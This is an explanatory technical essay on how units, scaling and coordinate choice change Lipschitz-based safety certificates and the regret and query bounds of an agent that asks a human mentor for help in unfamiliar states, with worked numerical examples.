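# How units, scaling and coordinate choice affect distance-based safety guarantees for agents in the physical world

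## What a Lipschitz guarantee says and how it changes with units

A distance-based safety guarantee is a mathematical statement that if a machine is safe in one situation, it is also safe in every situation close enough to it. Engineers and computer scientists use such guarantees for robots, vehicles, aircraft controllers and other agents that learn part of their behaviour from experience. Nobody can test such an agent in every situation it may meet, because positions, speeds and temperatures vary continuously and some tests would cause catastrophic, irreversible harm. Testers therefore examine a finite number of situations and rely on a limit to how steeply danger can rise between them. Mathematicians call a function that obeys such a limit Lipschitz continuous, after the mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz.

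Calling two situations "close enough" requires a way to measure the distance between them. For two points on a map, a ruler is enough. But when a machine's situation includes a position, a velocity and a temperature, somebody has to decide how many kelvins count for as much as one metre. Programmers often make this choice by default when they record the quantities in whatever units the sensors deliver. The choice can change the number of tests behind a guarantee by a factor of thousands, and handling it carelessly can make the guarantee false.

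### States, distances and margins

A state is the list of quantities that describes the agent's situation at one moment. For example, a small machine's state might consist of its position x in metres, velocity v in metres per second and temperature T in kelvins. A metric is a rule that gives the distance between any two states. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro, 2021) gives the standard conditions: the distance is the same in both directions, it is zero only between identical states, and the distance between two states is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third state (the triangle inequality).

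The usual choice is the Euclidean metric, which squares the difference in each entry, adds the squares and takes the square root. Squared metres and squared kelvins cannot be added, so the formula needs weights that convert differences in unlike quantities into one distance. Using raw SI values implicitly gives every entry the same weight, so a difference of one metre counts as much as a difference of one metre per second or one kelvin.

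Let f(s) be the safety value of a state s. Higher values are safer, and a state counts as unsafe when its value falls to a set limit. Risk is −f(s). The margin m is the measured safety value minus the limit. The Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which the values of f at any two states differ by at most L times the distance between those two states. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) write the constant with two subscripts, one for the metric on the inputs and one for the metric on the outputs. The subscripts are a useful reminder that a function's Lipschitz constant depends on both metrics.

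For a function of a single number, L is the steepest slope. The course notes *Lipschitz MDPs* (2023) list some examples. The function |x| has L = 1. The square root has no finite L on the interval from 0 to 1, because it becomes infinitely steep at 0. The function x² has no finite L on the whole line, because it keeps getting steeper.

The guarantee follows in two lines. By the definition of L, any other state s′ satisfies

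f(s′) ≥ f(s) − L · d(s, s′).

If f(s) exceeds the limit by m, then f(s′) stays above the limit as long as L · d(s, s′) < m. One safe state with margin m therefore certifies a ball of radius m/L around it. With many tested states, the most favourable bound applies at each new point, as in *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces* (Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues, 2021), and the certified region is the union of all the balls. Local generalization, the assumption that lets an agent reuse a human mentor's choice in nearby states, has the same form. The radius halves for comparisons between two actions. In *Lipschitz MDPs*, the best action at a state remains best within a distance equal to the value gap divided by 2L, since one action's value can fall while the other's rises.

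Now some numbers. Suppose the machine's risk rises by 0.1 per metre, by 0.05 per m/s and by 0.002 per kelvin, and a test has found a state with a margin of 0.1. The steepest way to raise the risk is to move in all three quantities at once, in proportion to their slopes, and along that direction the slope is

L = √(0.1² + 0.05² + 0.002²) ≈ 0.112.

The certified radius is 0.1/0.112 ≈ 0.89. If the other two quantities stay fixed, the ball allows a change of 0.89 m in position, 0.89 m/s in velocity, or 0.89 K in temperature. The machine could tolerate changes of 1 m, 2 m/s or 50 K before using up the margin. The certificate therefore covers about 89% of the tolerable change in position, 45% in velocity and 2% in temperature.

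### Three rules for changing the description

Multiplying every coordinate by the same factor c multiplies every distance by c but leaves the changes in f as they were, so L becomes L/c. The radius m/L becomes c·m/L, in proportion to the coordinates, so the ball contains exactly the same states and the guarantee is unchanged.

Similarly, multiplying the safety value f by a positive constant c multiplies both the margin and L by c, so their ratio does not change. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) contains an example. Its method evaluates a function g on a grid and accepts if g ≤ −Lτ at every grid point, where τ measures how coarse the grid is. Scaling g by c changes the test to c·g ≤ −cLτ, which is equivalent to the original inequality.

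Trouble starts when the factors differ. If coordinate i grows by a factor cᵢ, the slope along it shrinks by cᵢ, and for a function with constant slopes aᵢ the new constant is

L′ = √(Σ (aᵢ/cᵢ)²).

For any Lipschitz function, L′ lies between L divided by the largest factor and L divided by the smallest. If we record the machine's position in millimetres and leave the other units unchanged, the risk rises by 0.0001 per millimetre, and L′ = √(0.0001² + 0.05² + 0.002²) ≈ 0.050. The radius increases from 0.89 to 2.0, but for position that now means 2 mm instead of 0.89 m. The allowed change in position has shrunk by a factor of about 450, although neither the machine nor the test result has changed. The allowed change in velocity has grown from 0.89 to 2.0 m/s, which is nearly the largest the machine can tolerate.

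Reparameterization means describing the same states with different coordinates, and a change of units is the simplest kind. Suppose x is replaced by u = g(x), where g is smooth and always rises or always falls, with a slope that is never zero. By the chain rule, the slope of f in the new coordinate is f′(x)/g′(x), so a slope that was constant in x may vary in u. L is the largest absolute value of that ratio. If the machine runs between 300 K and 400 K and an engineer records inverse temperature 1/T instead of T, then g′ = −1/T², and the slope of 0.002 per kelvin becomes, in absolute value, 0.002·T² per inverse kelvin. This is 180 at 300 K and 320 at 400 K, so L = 320. For a margin of 0.1 and a change in temperature alone, a test at 300 K then certifies states up to 331 K, compared with 350 K in the original description. When several coordinates change at once, the composition lemma of Asadi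 and colleagues applies, by which the constant of two functions applied in turn is at most the product of their constants. The new L is therefore at most the old L times the constant of the map that converts new coordinates back into old ones.

Changing the coordinate can also create or remove a Lipschitz constant. The function f = √x has no Lipschitz constant near 0, but in the coordinate u = √x it becomes f = u, which has L = 1. The function f = x has L = 1, but it has no Lipschitz constant on the interval from 0 to 1 when the coordinate is u = x², because its slope with respect to u is 1/(2x), which grows without limit as x approaches 0.

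### How many tests a range of states needs

To certify a whole operating range, testers must cover it with balls, each centred on a tested state that was safe. The covering number is the smallest number of balls of a given radius needed to cover the range. Suppose the machine's range spans 100 m, 20 m/s and 100 K.

Exact covering numbers are awkward to compute, but counting cubes gives an upper limit. A cube of side 2r/√3 just fits inside a ball of radius r, so the box needs no more balls than the number of such cubes that cover it. In SI units the side is 1.03 and the count is 97 × 20 × 97, about 188,000. With position in millimetres the side is 2.31 and the count is 43,336 × 9 × 44, about 17 million. An exact count would also be much larger in millimetres, because the balls together must have at least the volume of the box. That alone requires 6.0 million balls, about thirty times the upper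 limit in SI units.

A different bound does much better than either. Write down each quantity's own sensitivity and add up:

change in risk ≤ 0.1·|Δx| + 0.05·|Δv| + 0.002·|ΔT|.

Each term is a slope times a difference, so the units cancel, and millimetres give the same total as metres. If each quantity uses a third of the margin, the state can differ from the tested one by up to 0.33 m, 0.67 m/s and 16.7 K in either direction. Each cell then measures 0.67 m by 1.33 m/s by 33.3 K, and 150 × 15 × 3 = 6,750 cells fill the box. Equal thirds are the best split for cells of this shape, because the product of three shares with a fixed sum is largest when the shares are equal.

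Multiplying position by 0.1, velocity by 0.05 and temperature by 0.002 makes all three slopes 1, and the Euclidean recipe then gives the same 6,750 cells. The table compares this scaling with the others, including one that looks sensible, which divides every quantity by its range so that each runs from 0 to 1.

| Coordinates | L | Radius | Reach in position alone | Reach in velocity alone | Reach in temperature alone | Cubes to fill the box |
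|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI units | 0.112 | 0.89 | 0.89 m | 0.89 m/s | 0.89 K | 188,000 |
| Position in millimetres | 0.050 | 2.0 | 2.0 mm | 2.0 m/s | 2.0 K | 17 million |
| Each quantity divided by its range | 10.05 | 0.0099 | 0.99 m | 0.20 m/s | 0.99 K | 681,000 |
| Each quantity multiplied by its slope | 1.73 | 0.058 | 0.58 m | 1.15 m/s | 28.9 K | 6,750 |

Dividing each quantity by its range removes the units but still requires more than three times as many cubes as using SI units. A quantity's range depends on where the machine goes and has no particular connection to how dangerous a change in that quantity is.

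Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad (2025), in *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems*, built a safety filter for a flexible aircraft wing whose state combines a vertical displacement, two angles and two velocities. To estimate how sensitive the wing's dynamics are, they measure the response in a weighted Euclidean norm that divides each entry by its typical magnitude. The filter then predicts how far each entry of the next state can deviate from its value in a verified safe state, and accepts the action only if every deviation fits within that entry's own margin. The norm still affects the result through the estimated constants, but displacement and angle margins don't have to be traded off against each other.

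*Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Neural Optimal Control* (Strong, Surya and colleagues, 2026) tests how much separate sensitivities improve control. The method takes recorded motions of a machine with unknown dynamics, uses a sensitivity bound to work out the worst behaviour consistent with the records, and chooses controls to guard against it. On a test problem with two state variables and 50 randomly placed records, controllers that used one constant for the state and one for the control had an average cost of 4.10. With a full table of sensitivities the cost was 3.11, and the best possible was 2.96. The paper's lunar lander example shows why the table helps. The lander has six state variables: two positions, two velocities, an angle and a rate of turn. Only five of the 36 entries in its table of state sensitivities are nonzero. A single constant computed from the same table is about 17, and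 the bound applies that rate even to a shift in position, which has no effect on how the lander moves. Using the finer bound requires knowing the separate slopes, or at least safe upper limits for them.

### Sound, vacuous and unsound

A guarantee is sound if it is true, and vacuous if it is true but rules nothing out. The guarantee in every row of the table is sound, including the one with 17 million cubes. In each row, L is the correct constant for the metric in use, so no state inside a certified ball has a risk above the limit. The choice of units affects only how conservative the guarantee is.

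A Lipschitz guarantee can be so conservative that it is vacuous. Le Lan and colleagues describe the identity metric, which puts every two different states at distance 1. Under this metric, every bounded function is Lipschitz. If the safety value runs from 0 to 1, then L = 1, and a margin of 0.1 certifies a ball of radius 0.1, which contains only the tested state. The guarantee is then only that a state identical to a safe state is safe, which is true for any machine.

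A guarantee can also become unsound when someone reuses a value of L, or a distance threshold, in different units without converting it. Suppose an engineer calculates L = 0.050 from logs in millimetres, and a colleague uses it on a machine that reports metres. The colleague gets a certified radius of 0.1/0.050 = 2.0, which now means 2 m. A move of 2 m raises the risk by 0.2, twice the margin, so the certificate approves an unsafe state. The opposite mistake only reduces performance. If L = 0.112 from the metre logs is applied to millimetre data, it is larger than the 0.050 those data require, so the certified ball is smaller than necessary. A bare threshold such as "treat any state within 2.0 of a tested one as familiar" can fail in the same way, and the error is harder to catch because there is no slope to check.

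The asymmetry between overestimating and underestimating sensitivity is general. When Strong and colleagues deliberately doubled their sensitivity bounds, the average cost rose by 4 to 34 per cent, depending on the data. Quadrupling the bounds raised it by 10 to 61 per cent. They did not test bounds that were too small, because those break the guarantee. Estimated constants are therefore a concern even when the units are right, since the estimate may be too low. Kostelac and colleagues estimate L while the wing is flying, from the response to a very small perturbation at the current state. This gives the local slope, but the slope may be steeper somewhere between the current state and the verified one.

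Units of time matter too, and a mistake in them causes larger errors for higher-order derivatives. A shield is a component that blocks an agent's action when it would break a safety rule. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) covers shields that limit velocity, acceleration and higher derivatives. If a program counts time in sampling periods, the paper's conversion multiplies the limit on a derivative of order k by the period to the power k. An acceleration limit of 3 m/s² with a period of 0.1 s becomes 0.03 m per period squared. If the limit is left at 3, the shield permits a hundred times the intended acceleration. If the program also stores positions as grid cells, the conversion needs another factor for the grid spacing.

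### A metric that makes any continuous function Lipschitz

So far L has been a property to measure once the metric is in place. It is also possible to start from the function and build a metric to suit it. Let d be any metric and f any continuous safety value, however steep, and define

d_f(x, y) = d(x, y) + |f(x) − f(y)|.

This sum is a metric. It is symmetric, it is zero only for identical states because d is, and it obeys the triangle inequality because both of its terms do. The function f is 1-Lipschitz under this metric because |f(x) − f(y)| is one of two non-negative terms and so cannot exceed their sum.

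The same sequences converge to the same states under d_f as under d. If a sequence approaches x under d_f, it also approaches x under d, because d is never larger than d_f. If it approaches x under d, then f approaches f(x) by continuity, so both terms of d_f go to zero and the sequence approaches x under d_f. Multiplying the second term by a factor K changes the bound on f's Lipschitz constant from 1 to 1/K.

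The construction fails for a function f that jumps. Suppose states x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on approach x, but f(xₙ) always differs from f(x) by at least some fixed amount j > 0. In any metric with the same notion of convergence, the distance from xₙ to x goes to zero. A Lipschitz bound would then force the difference in f to zero as well, which is impossible because that difference is at least j. So f is not Lipschitz under any such metric, whatever its units, weights or coordinates. The identity metric avoids this argument only because no sequence of states different from x approaches x under it.

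Together, the two results mean that if we know only that a safety value is Lipschitz under some metric, we know only that it is continuous. The certificate that comes with d_f is sound but doesn't help. Checking whether a new state y lies within distance m of the tested state x requires computing |f(x) − f(y)|, which requires knowing the safety of y, and the certificate was supposed to supply that. A Lipschitz assumption is informative only if whoever chooses the metric does so without knowing f.

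Gołębiowski (2024), in *Remetrizing dynamical systems to control distances of points in time*, cites as well known that a single metric of this kind can make every function in a family Lipschitz if the family is equicontinuous, meaning that near each point one neighbourhood keeps all the functions within a given tolerance of their values at that point. Artstein and Beer (2024), in *Making Continuous Functions Lipschitz*, showed that the bounded continuous functions in a family can all be Lipschitz under one metric, each with its own constant, exactly when the family splits into countably many pieces that are each equicontinuous at every point. Any finite or countable list of safety measures meets this condition, so the Lipschitz assumption remains empty when more measures are added.

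*Topics in Random Matrices and Statistical Machine Learning* (2018), a machine-learning text, contains an in-between case. Its lemma covers uniformly continuous functions with values between 0 and 1, and its construction of a metric starts from the largest change the function makes over any given distance. For the square root, the largest change over a distance δ is √δ, and the square root is 1-Lipschitz under the metric √|x − y|. This approach requires a bound on how much f can change over any given distance, but not knowledge of f at every state. Such a bound is the same sort of assumption as a Lipschitz constant and needs the same sort of evidence.

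One might hope that the machine's dynamics are less pliable than its safety value. For dynamics the function takes the present state to the next one, and the same metric has to measure both, so stretching it on one side stretches it on the other. Popławski (2024), in *All iterated function systems are Lipschitz up to an equivalent metric*, proved that this hardly matters. Pick any small ε > 0 and any continuous map f from a space to itself, and adjust d so that it never exceeds 1. Then define the new distance as

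d(x, y) + Σ d(fⁿ(x), fⁿ(y))/(1+ε)ⁿ,

where fⁿ means n steps of the dynamics and the sum runs over all n from 1 upwards. The new distance is today's gap plus a discounted sum of all future gaps. Taking one step shifts each term of the sum one place forward and so costs a single factor of 1+ε, which makes f (1+ε)-Lipschitz. Gołębiowski found a metric for each such map under which n steps have a constant of at most log(n+2), about 4.6 after a hundred steps. Computing the distance between two states this way means knowing where both of them will go, for ever.

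Some features of the dynamics stay the same when the metric changes. The tent map stretches the interval from 0 to 1 to twice its length and folds it back, and Gołębiowski shows that no metric that preserves the usual convergence brings its Lipschitz constant down to 1, even after many steps. Whether a machine pulls some nearby states apart is therefore partly a fact about the machine, although how fast it does so depends on the metric.

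### Jumps in practice, and where the metric comes from

Jumps matter in practice because real safety values have them. Gottesman and colleagues argue that they are the normal case in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. In their example, a swimmer swims against a current towards a goal. The total reward the swimmer can expect drops abruptly at each point where the goal becomes one stroke further away, so L is infinite. They propose replacing L with a coarse-grained constant L_α, the steepest average slope between states at least α apart, which is finite for any bounded function on a bounded space.

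The substitute weakens the safety guarantee for states closer together than α, because its bound on the change in value, L_α·(d + 2α), does not shrink to zero as the distance d does. For a function that is flat except for a single jump of size J, L_α = J/α, so the bound is never less than 2J. Testing a state therefore certifies its near neighbours only if the tested state's margin is more than twice the jump. That may be tolerable if the jump is a lost stroke, but hardly any margin is big enough if it is a fall off a ledge.

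Theorists mostly take the metric as given, even though much depends on it. Yang, Ni and Wang (2019), in *Learning to Control in Metric Space with Optimal Regret*, mention robots whose state is a vector of positions, velocities and accelerations, and then assume that "a proper notion of distance between states is given". Touati, Ali Taiga and Bellemare (2020), in *Zooming for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces*, start from a space with a "natural metric" and, without loss of generality, scale it so that no distance exceeds 1. This is legitimate because it multiplies all distances by the same factor, and L changes to compensate. For the three-quantity machine in SI units, the greatest distance in the box is about 143, so L would go from 0.112 to 16, but the relative weights of metres and kelvins would stay the same.

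This division of labour is reasonable for a theorem about arbitrary metric spaces, but it hides the effect of units from anyone who reads only the headline result. Yang and colleagues bound the reward an agent loses while learning, and the bound grows with the number of trials at a rate set by the dimension of the space. The machine's state space has dimension 3 in both metres and millimetres, so the ninetyfold difference between 188,000 cubes and 17 million appears in the constant factors.

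Le Lan and colleagues complained in 2021 that a number of papers assume well-behaved neighbourhoods and leave it to future work to specify them. Gottesman and colleagues argued that the usual smoothness assumption concerns the metric more than the function, and asked for a metric that reflects how quickly an agent can get from one state to another. An engineer can check this property against the machine's dynamics without first knowing which states are dangerous. It rules out some obvious choices, such as straight-line distance in a maze, where two points a few centimetres apart on opposite sides of a wall may be many steps apart for the agent.

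## An agent that asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar states

A human mentor can show an agent the safe action, which a metric alone can't identify. The agent compares its current state with the states it has already asked about, acts alone if one of them is similar, and otherwise asks for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, under some assumptions about the mentor and the environment, such an agent can become nearly as safe as its mentor while asking less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards. Both papers treat a state as a list of n numbers and measure similarity by Euclidean distance, so the units of those numbers affect when the agent asks.

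### Chances that multiply

Time runs in steps from 1 to T. At each step the agent sees a state s_t and chooses an action a_t, with the option of asking the mentor first. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and a mentor who receives a question shows the action that the mentor's own policy π^m assigns to s_t. The payoff μ_t(s_t, a_t) is the probability that the step passes without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The agent's chance of getting through all T steps is therefore the product

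μ₁(s₁, a₁) · μ₂(s₂, a₂) · … · μ_T(s_T, a_T).

Small risks add up quickly when the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step are multiplied together. With a one-in-a-million risk at each step, the agent has only a 37% chance of getting through a million steps. In most theory of online learning, where an agent learns while it acts, the goal is to reduce the average loss per step to zero. An average loss of one in a million would look like success by that standard. Plaut and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which total regret (the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's) must approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows.

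The definition of regret has changed between versions. In a conference presentation, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) replaced the difference of the two products with the expected difference of their logarithms. The later paper keeps the logarithms and adds a simpler additive regret, the expected sum over all steps of μ_t(s_t, π^m(s_t)) − μ_t(s_t, a_t). The additive form is defined even when a payoff is zero, while the logarithm is not. It also bounds the extra chance of catastrophe, because the difference between two products of probabilities is at most the sum of the step-by-step differences, as long as the mentor is at least as safe as the agent at each step.

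All three definitions compare the agent with the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor can have low regret and still cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications for which no mentor is nearly always safe. The agent never observes μ. In practice people find out whether a catastrophe happened, but not how likely it was.

### What local generalization assumes

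The mentor's answers are useful beyond the exact states in which the mentor gave them only if they carry over to similar states. Local generalization is the assumption that they do. For some L > 0, all states s and s′ and every step t,

|μ_t(s, π^m(s)) − μ_t(s, π^m(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖,

where ‖s − s′‖ is the Euclidean distance. Both terms on the left are payoffs in the same state s. The first is the payoff of the action the mentor would choose there, and the second is the payoff of the action the mentor chose in s′.

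This assumption differs from ordinary Lipschitz continuity, which compares one action in two states. Suppose a vehicle drives onto an icy bridge and every action suddenly becomes more dangerous. The payoff jumps, but if the mentor would drive at the same speed on both sides of the jump, the left side of the inequality is zero and the assumption holds. The assumption limits payoffs only where the mentor's action changes. It can fail for a walking robot near a ledge, where the mentor says "step forward" up to some point and "stop" immediately after it. If a forward step is safe before that point and fatal just past it, a robot that reuses the earlier answer loses the whole payoff however close the two states are, so no finite L is large enough.

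Lipschitz continuity does imply local generalization when the mentor always chooses the safest action, although the constant doubles from L to 2L. Plaut and colleagues prove this by comparing the mentor's actions for two states, s and s′. The mentor's action for s′ has a payoff in s that is lower than its payoff in s′ by at most L times the distance between the states. In s′, that action is at least as good as the mentor's action for s, whose own payoff differs between the two states by at most L times the distance. Using the mentor's action for s′ in s therefore loses at most 2L times the distance.

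Because μ is a probability and has no unit, L is measured per unit of distance, so it is per metre if the coordinates are in metres.

### Two ways to fail

Local generalization alone does not keep an agent safe if it rarely asks for help. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, every algorithm has regret approaching 1 in some environments. The agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This is true even if the states are drawn independently from the interval between 0 and 1, and even if the agent knows L and all the states in advance.

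The construction divides the interval into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other action's payoff is 1 at the edges of the section and dips slightly in the middle, as steeply as L allows. A coin flip for each section decides which action is safe. Because both actions have a payoff of 1 at every edge, the coin flips can be independent without breaking local generalization, and the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the others.

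Suppose L = 1, T = one million, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks for help 100 times. It has learned about at most 1% of the sections and has to guess in the rest, so it is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess carries a risk of at most 0.00005, and 0.000025 on average. The risks from half a million wrong guesses add up to 12.5, so the chance of survival is about e^(−12.5), or four in a million.

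This mentor's policy contains 10,000 unrelated decisions, and the number of decisions in the construction grows with T. To exclude such mentors, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of states on which the policies in the class can produce every combination of two actions. The class of policies with a single cut-off, such as "brake whenever the speed exceeds some limit", has VC dimension 1.

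A simple policy class is not enough either. In the other construction, the mentor chooses action 1 in one secret section and action 0 everywhere else, which is a policy of VC dimension 2. Any deviation from the mentor's choice is immediately fatal, so local generalization fails. An agent that asks for help in only a small share of the sections will probably miss the secret one, and it cannot tell that section apart from the others it has not asked about. Over enough steps, some state will almost surely fall in the secret section, and a single mistake makes the whole product zero. The positive result needs both assumptions because the simple class limits how many mistakes the agent makes, while local generalization limits how much harm each one does.

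### The algorithm

The agent in the later paper combines a default learner with a check of whether the current state is familiar. The default learner can be any standard algorithm that predicts the mentor's actions well when mistakes are harmless.

1. The agent observes the state, and the default learner proposes an action.
2. The agent goes through its record of unfamiliar states in which it asked for help. It keeps only those where the mentor chose the proposed action, and finds the distance from the present state to the nearest of them.
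3. If that distance is greater than a threshold ε, or if no such state exists, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and adds the state and the action to the record.
4. If the distance is at most ε, the agent takes the proposed action.
5. On a random fraction k/T of all steps, the agent asks the mentor in any case and uses the answer to train the default learner.

In the paper's worked example, the default learner is a weighted vote among a finite set of policies that approximates the whole class. The learner picks each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the vote. When a training answer arrives, the weight of every policy that would have chosen wrongly falls by a factor of about 2.7 relative to the policies that were right.

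Step 2 counts only records in which the mentor chose the proposed action, and this restriction is important for safety. Suppose the agent is one centimetre from a state in which the mentor chose "stop", and the default learner proposes "go". The "stop" record does not make "go" familiar, so the agent acts alone only if the mentor chose "go" in some other state within ε.

### The bounds

Let R be an upper bound on the expected number of steps on which the default learner's proposal differs from the mentor's action. Whenever the agent follows a wrong proposal, the mentor chose that same action in some state within ε. By local generalization the mistake costs at most L·ε. The mistakes together therefore cost at most

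additive regret ≤ L · ε · R.

For the logarithmic regret, the same bound appears divided by the smallest payoff that can occur.

The number of questions has three parts. The random training questions number k on average. At most R questions come from unfamiliar states in which the default learner was wrong anyway. The rest come from unfamiliar states in which it was right, and among those with the same mentor action, any two must be more than ε apart, since otherwise the second would have counted as familiar. Only a limited number of points fit into a bounded region at that spacing. If the states the agent visits have a diameter D (the greatest distance between any two of them), the expected total is at most a constant times

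k + R + |A| · Dⁿ/εⁿ,

where |A| is the number of actions and Dⁿ stands for its expected value. Counting points that lie more than ε apart is closely related to the covering number, because once no more such points fit, balls of radius ε around them cover the region.

A smaller ε makes mistakes less harmful but increases the number of questions. Plaut and colleagues balance the two by choosing ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For three coordinates, regret then shrinks like T^(−1/8) times a logarithm, and the number of questions grows like T^(7/8). In the earlier paper the rates are T^(−1/7) and T^(13/14), so the later agent asks fewer questions but becomes safe slightly more slowly.

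The final theorem in the later paper also covers rewards. The setting is a Markov decision process, in which the present state and action fix the probabilities of the next state. A wrong action can trap the agent in bad states forever, since nobody resets it. Local generalization must now apply to those probabilities, so reusing the mentor's action from s′ must shift the distribution of the next state by at most L times the distance to s′. The proof splits the loss into two parts, one from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the agent's own states, and one from ending up in worse states than the mentor would have reached. The total loss of reward is at most R plus T times the bound on additive regret. Because that bound shrinks as T grows, the loss per step also goes to zero.

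### The same threshold in different units

The threshold ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) depends only on the number of steps T and the number of coordinates n, so it has no unit. The algorithm compares it with a distance, which does have one. For n = 3 and T = one million, ε = 10^(−1.5) ≈ 0.0316. If position is measured in metres, the agent treats a state as familiar if it is within 3 cm of a recorded one. If position is measured in millimetres, that distance becomes 0.03 mm, and in kilometres it becomes 32 m.

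The effect on the bounds is easy to follow when every coordinate grows by the same factor c. As before, L becomes L/c, while the diameter D becomes c·D. With ε fixed,

- the regret bound L·ε·R falls by a factor of c, and
- the query term |A|·Dⁿ/εⁿ rises by a factor of cⁿ.

For c = 1,000 and three coordinates, the regret bound is a thousand times smaller and the query term a billion times larger, but the exponents of T do not change. A common factor had no effect on the certificates with radius m/L, but here the radius is ε, which is not rescaled to compensate. The final query bound in the later paper shows this dependence on units, since it adds Dⁿ, which depends on the units, to the dimension of the policy class, which is a pure number.

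Rescaling the coordinates by unequal factors loosens the regret bound more than rescaling them all equally. For the earlier machine with a position, a velocity and a temperature, we assume that reusing a mentor's answer loses safety at the same rates at which the machine's risk rises, so L ≈ 0.112 in SI units. We also assume a policy class of VC dimension 1 and two actions, leave out a term for the smoothness of the states, and set all hidden constants to 1. With T = one million, k is about 178,000 and R is about 68, so the regret bound in SI units is 0.112 × 0.0316 × 68 ≈ 0.24. Measuring position in kilometres changes the slope from 0.1 per metre to 100 per kilometre, which raises L to about 100 and the bound to about 215.

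A bound of 215 is vacuous. Payoffs differ by at most 1, so the total loss from 68 mistakes is at most 68, even without any assumption about distance. The bound is vacuous even for a single mistake, because two states 32 m apart count as similar and the allowed loss over that distance is 3.2, while a probability can't change by more than 1.

The table gives both bounds for several descriptions of the machine, assuming that it visits its whole operating range in one million steps.

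| Coordinates | L | Regret bound | Query term |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI units | 0.112 | 0.24 | 180 billion |
| Position in millimetres | 0.050 | 0.11 | 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Position in kilometres | 100 | 215 | 67 billion |
| Each quantity divided by its range | 10.05 | 22 | 330,000 |
| Each quantity multiplied by its slope | 1.73 | 3.7 | 64 million |

No row combines a regret below 1 with fewer than a million questions. In SI units the regret bound looks good, but the query bound would allow the agent to ask at every step, and it might well do so. If a million states were spread evenly over the machine's range, a ball of radius 0.0316 would contain fewer than 0.001 of them on average, so almost every state would be unfamiliar. An agent that always asks trivially has no regret. Real machines tend to return to the same few operating conditions, which would reduce the number of questions, but the query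 bound accounts for this only through the diameter.

The theorems describe what happens as T grows and hold in every unit, but the choice of unit changes how long the user has to wait for a useful bound. In SI units the query term drops below T only after about 10²⁷ steps. With position in kilometres, the regret bound stays above 1 until T reaches about 2 × 10³⁰.

One repair is to write the threshold as a distance, ε = ℓ · T^(−1/(n+1)), where ℓ has the same unit as the coordinates. The published formula in effect sets ℓ to 1 in whatever unit the coordinates use. With ℓ = 1/L, multiplying all coordinates by a common factor c changes neither bound, because the regret bound becomes T^(−1/(n+1)) · R and the query term depends on D only through the product L·D. That product is dimensionless but still depends on the relative weights of the coordinates. It is 16 in SI units, about 5,000 with position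 in millimetres and about 10,000 with position in kilometres. The repair also requires knowing L.

Another option is to fix the scale of the states in advance. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) does this for a similar problem, in which an agent labels users' queries and can consult an expert. Every query is a point in a cube of side 1 or on a sphere of radius 1. The sphere suits text because the models that turn text into vectors usually produce vectors of length 1. Physical machines have no such convention, and dividing each quantity by its range, as in the fourth row of the table, gives a regret bound of 22.

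### Can any encoding serve?

Plaut and colleagues anticipate objections to the distance and write that the state can be any encoding of the agent's situation, not only its physical position. They give the example of two X-rays, one showing a 3 mm spot and the other a 3.1 mm spot. If the spots are also similar in density, location and so on, they probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk instead rises abruptly above 3 mm, local generalization may fail for an encoding that simply records the size. They argue that a more nuanced encoding would represent the two situations as dissimilar.

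They add that the agent does not need explicit access to a suitable encoding or knowledge of L. It only has to compute the distance from the present state to the nearest relevant state on record, which they consider easier than constructing the encoding. The earlier paper makes the same defence more strongly, arguing that a suitable encoding only has to exist and the agent need not know which one it is.

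The existence of a suitable encoding is a very weak condition, because any encoding can be made suitable by adding one coordinate, equal to the number of the mentor's action (0, 1, 2 and so on) multiplied by 1/L. If the mentor chooses the same action in two states, reusing the answer loses nothing. If the actions differ, the states are at least 1/L apart, so the assumption allows a loss of 1, which is the largest possible. Local generalization then holds for any mentor and any payoffs, including the robot at the ledge. But the agent can't compute distances in this encoding without knowing what the mentor would do in the present state, and if it knew that, it would have no reason to ask. The construction resembles the metric that makes any continuous function Lipschitz, but it doesn't require continuity.

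The nuanced encoding of the X-rays has a milder form of the same problem. Somebody has to know that the risk jumps between 3 mm and 3.1 mm to place them far apart. A radiologist may know this from earlier patients, in which case the encoding contains medical knowledge. An agent that starts with no prior knowledge, as Plaut and colleagues assume, would have to get that knowledge from whoever defined the distance.

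Even when the risk is smooth, what the agent does depends on the unit. With a threshold of 0.0316 and all else equal, the agent asks the doctor if distance is measured in millimetres, where the two spots are 0.1 apart, but relies on the earlier answer if it is measured in centimetres, where they are 0.01 apart. Both encodings satisfy local generalization, with values of L that differ by a factor of ten. The agent knows neither value and doesn't need to, which is an advantage when running the algorithm. But a hospital needs L, in the same units as the distance, to check whether the regret bound is below 1 after a given number of patients.

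The agent also needs n, the number of coordinates in the encoding, because the threshold depends on it. For a million steps, the threshold is 0.001 with one coordinate, 0.0316 with three and 0.28 with ten. Somebody therefore has to know how many coordinates the encoding has, even if its contents stay hidden.

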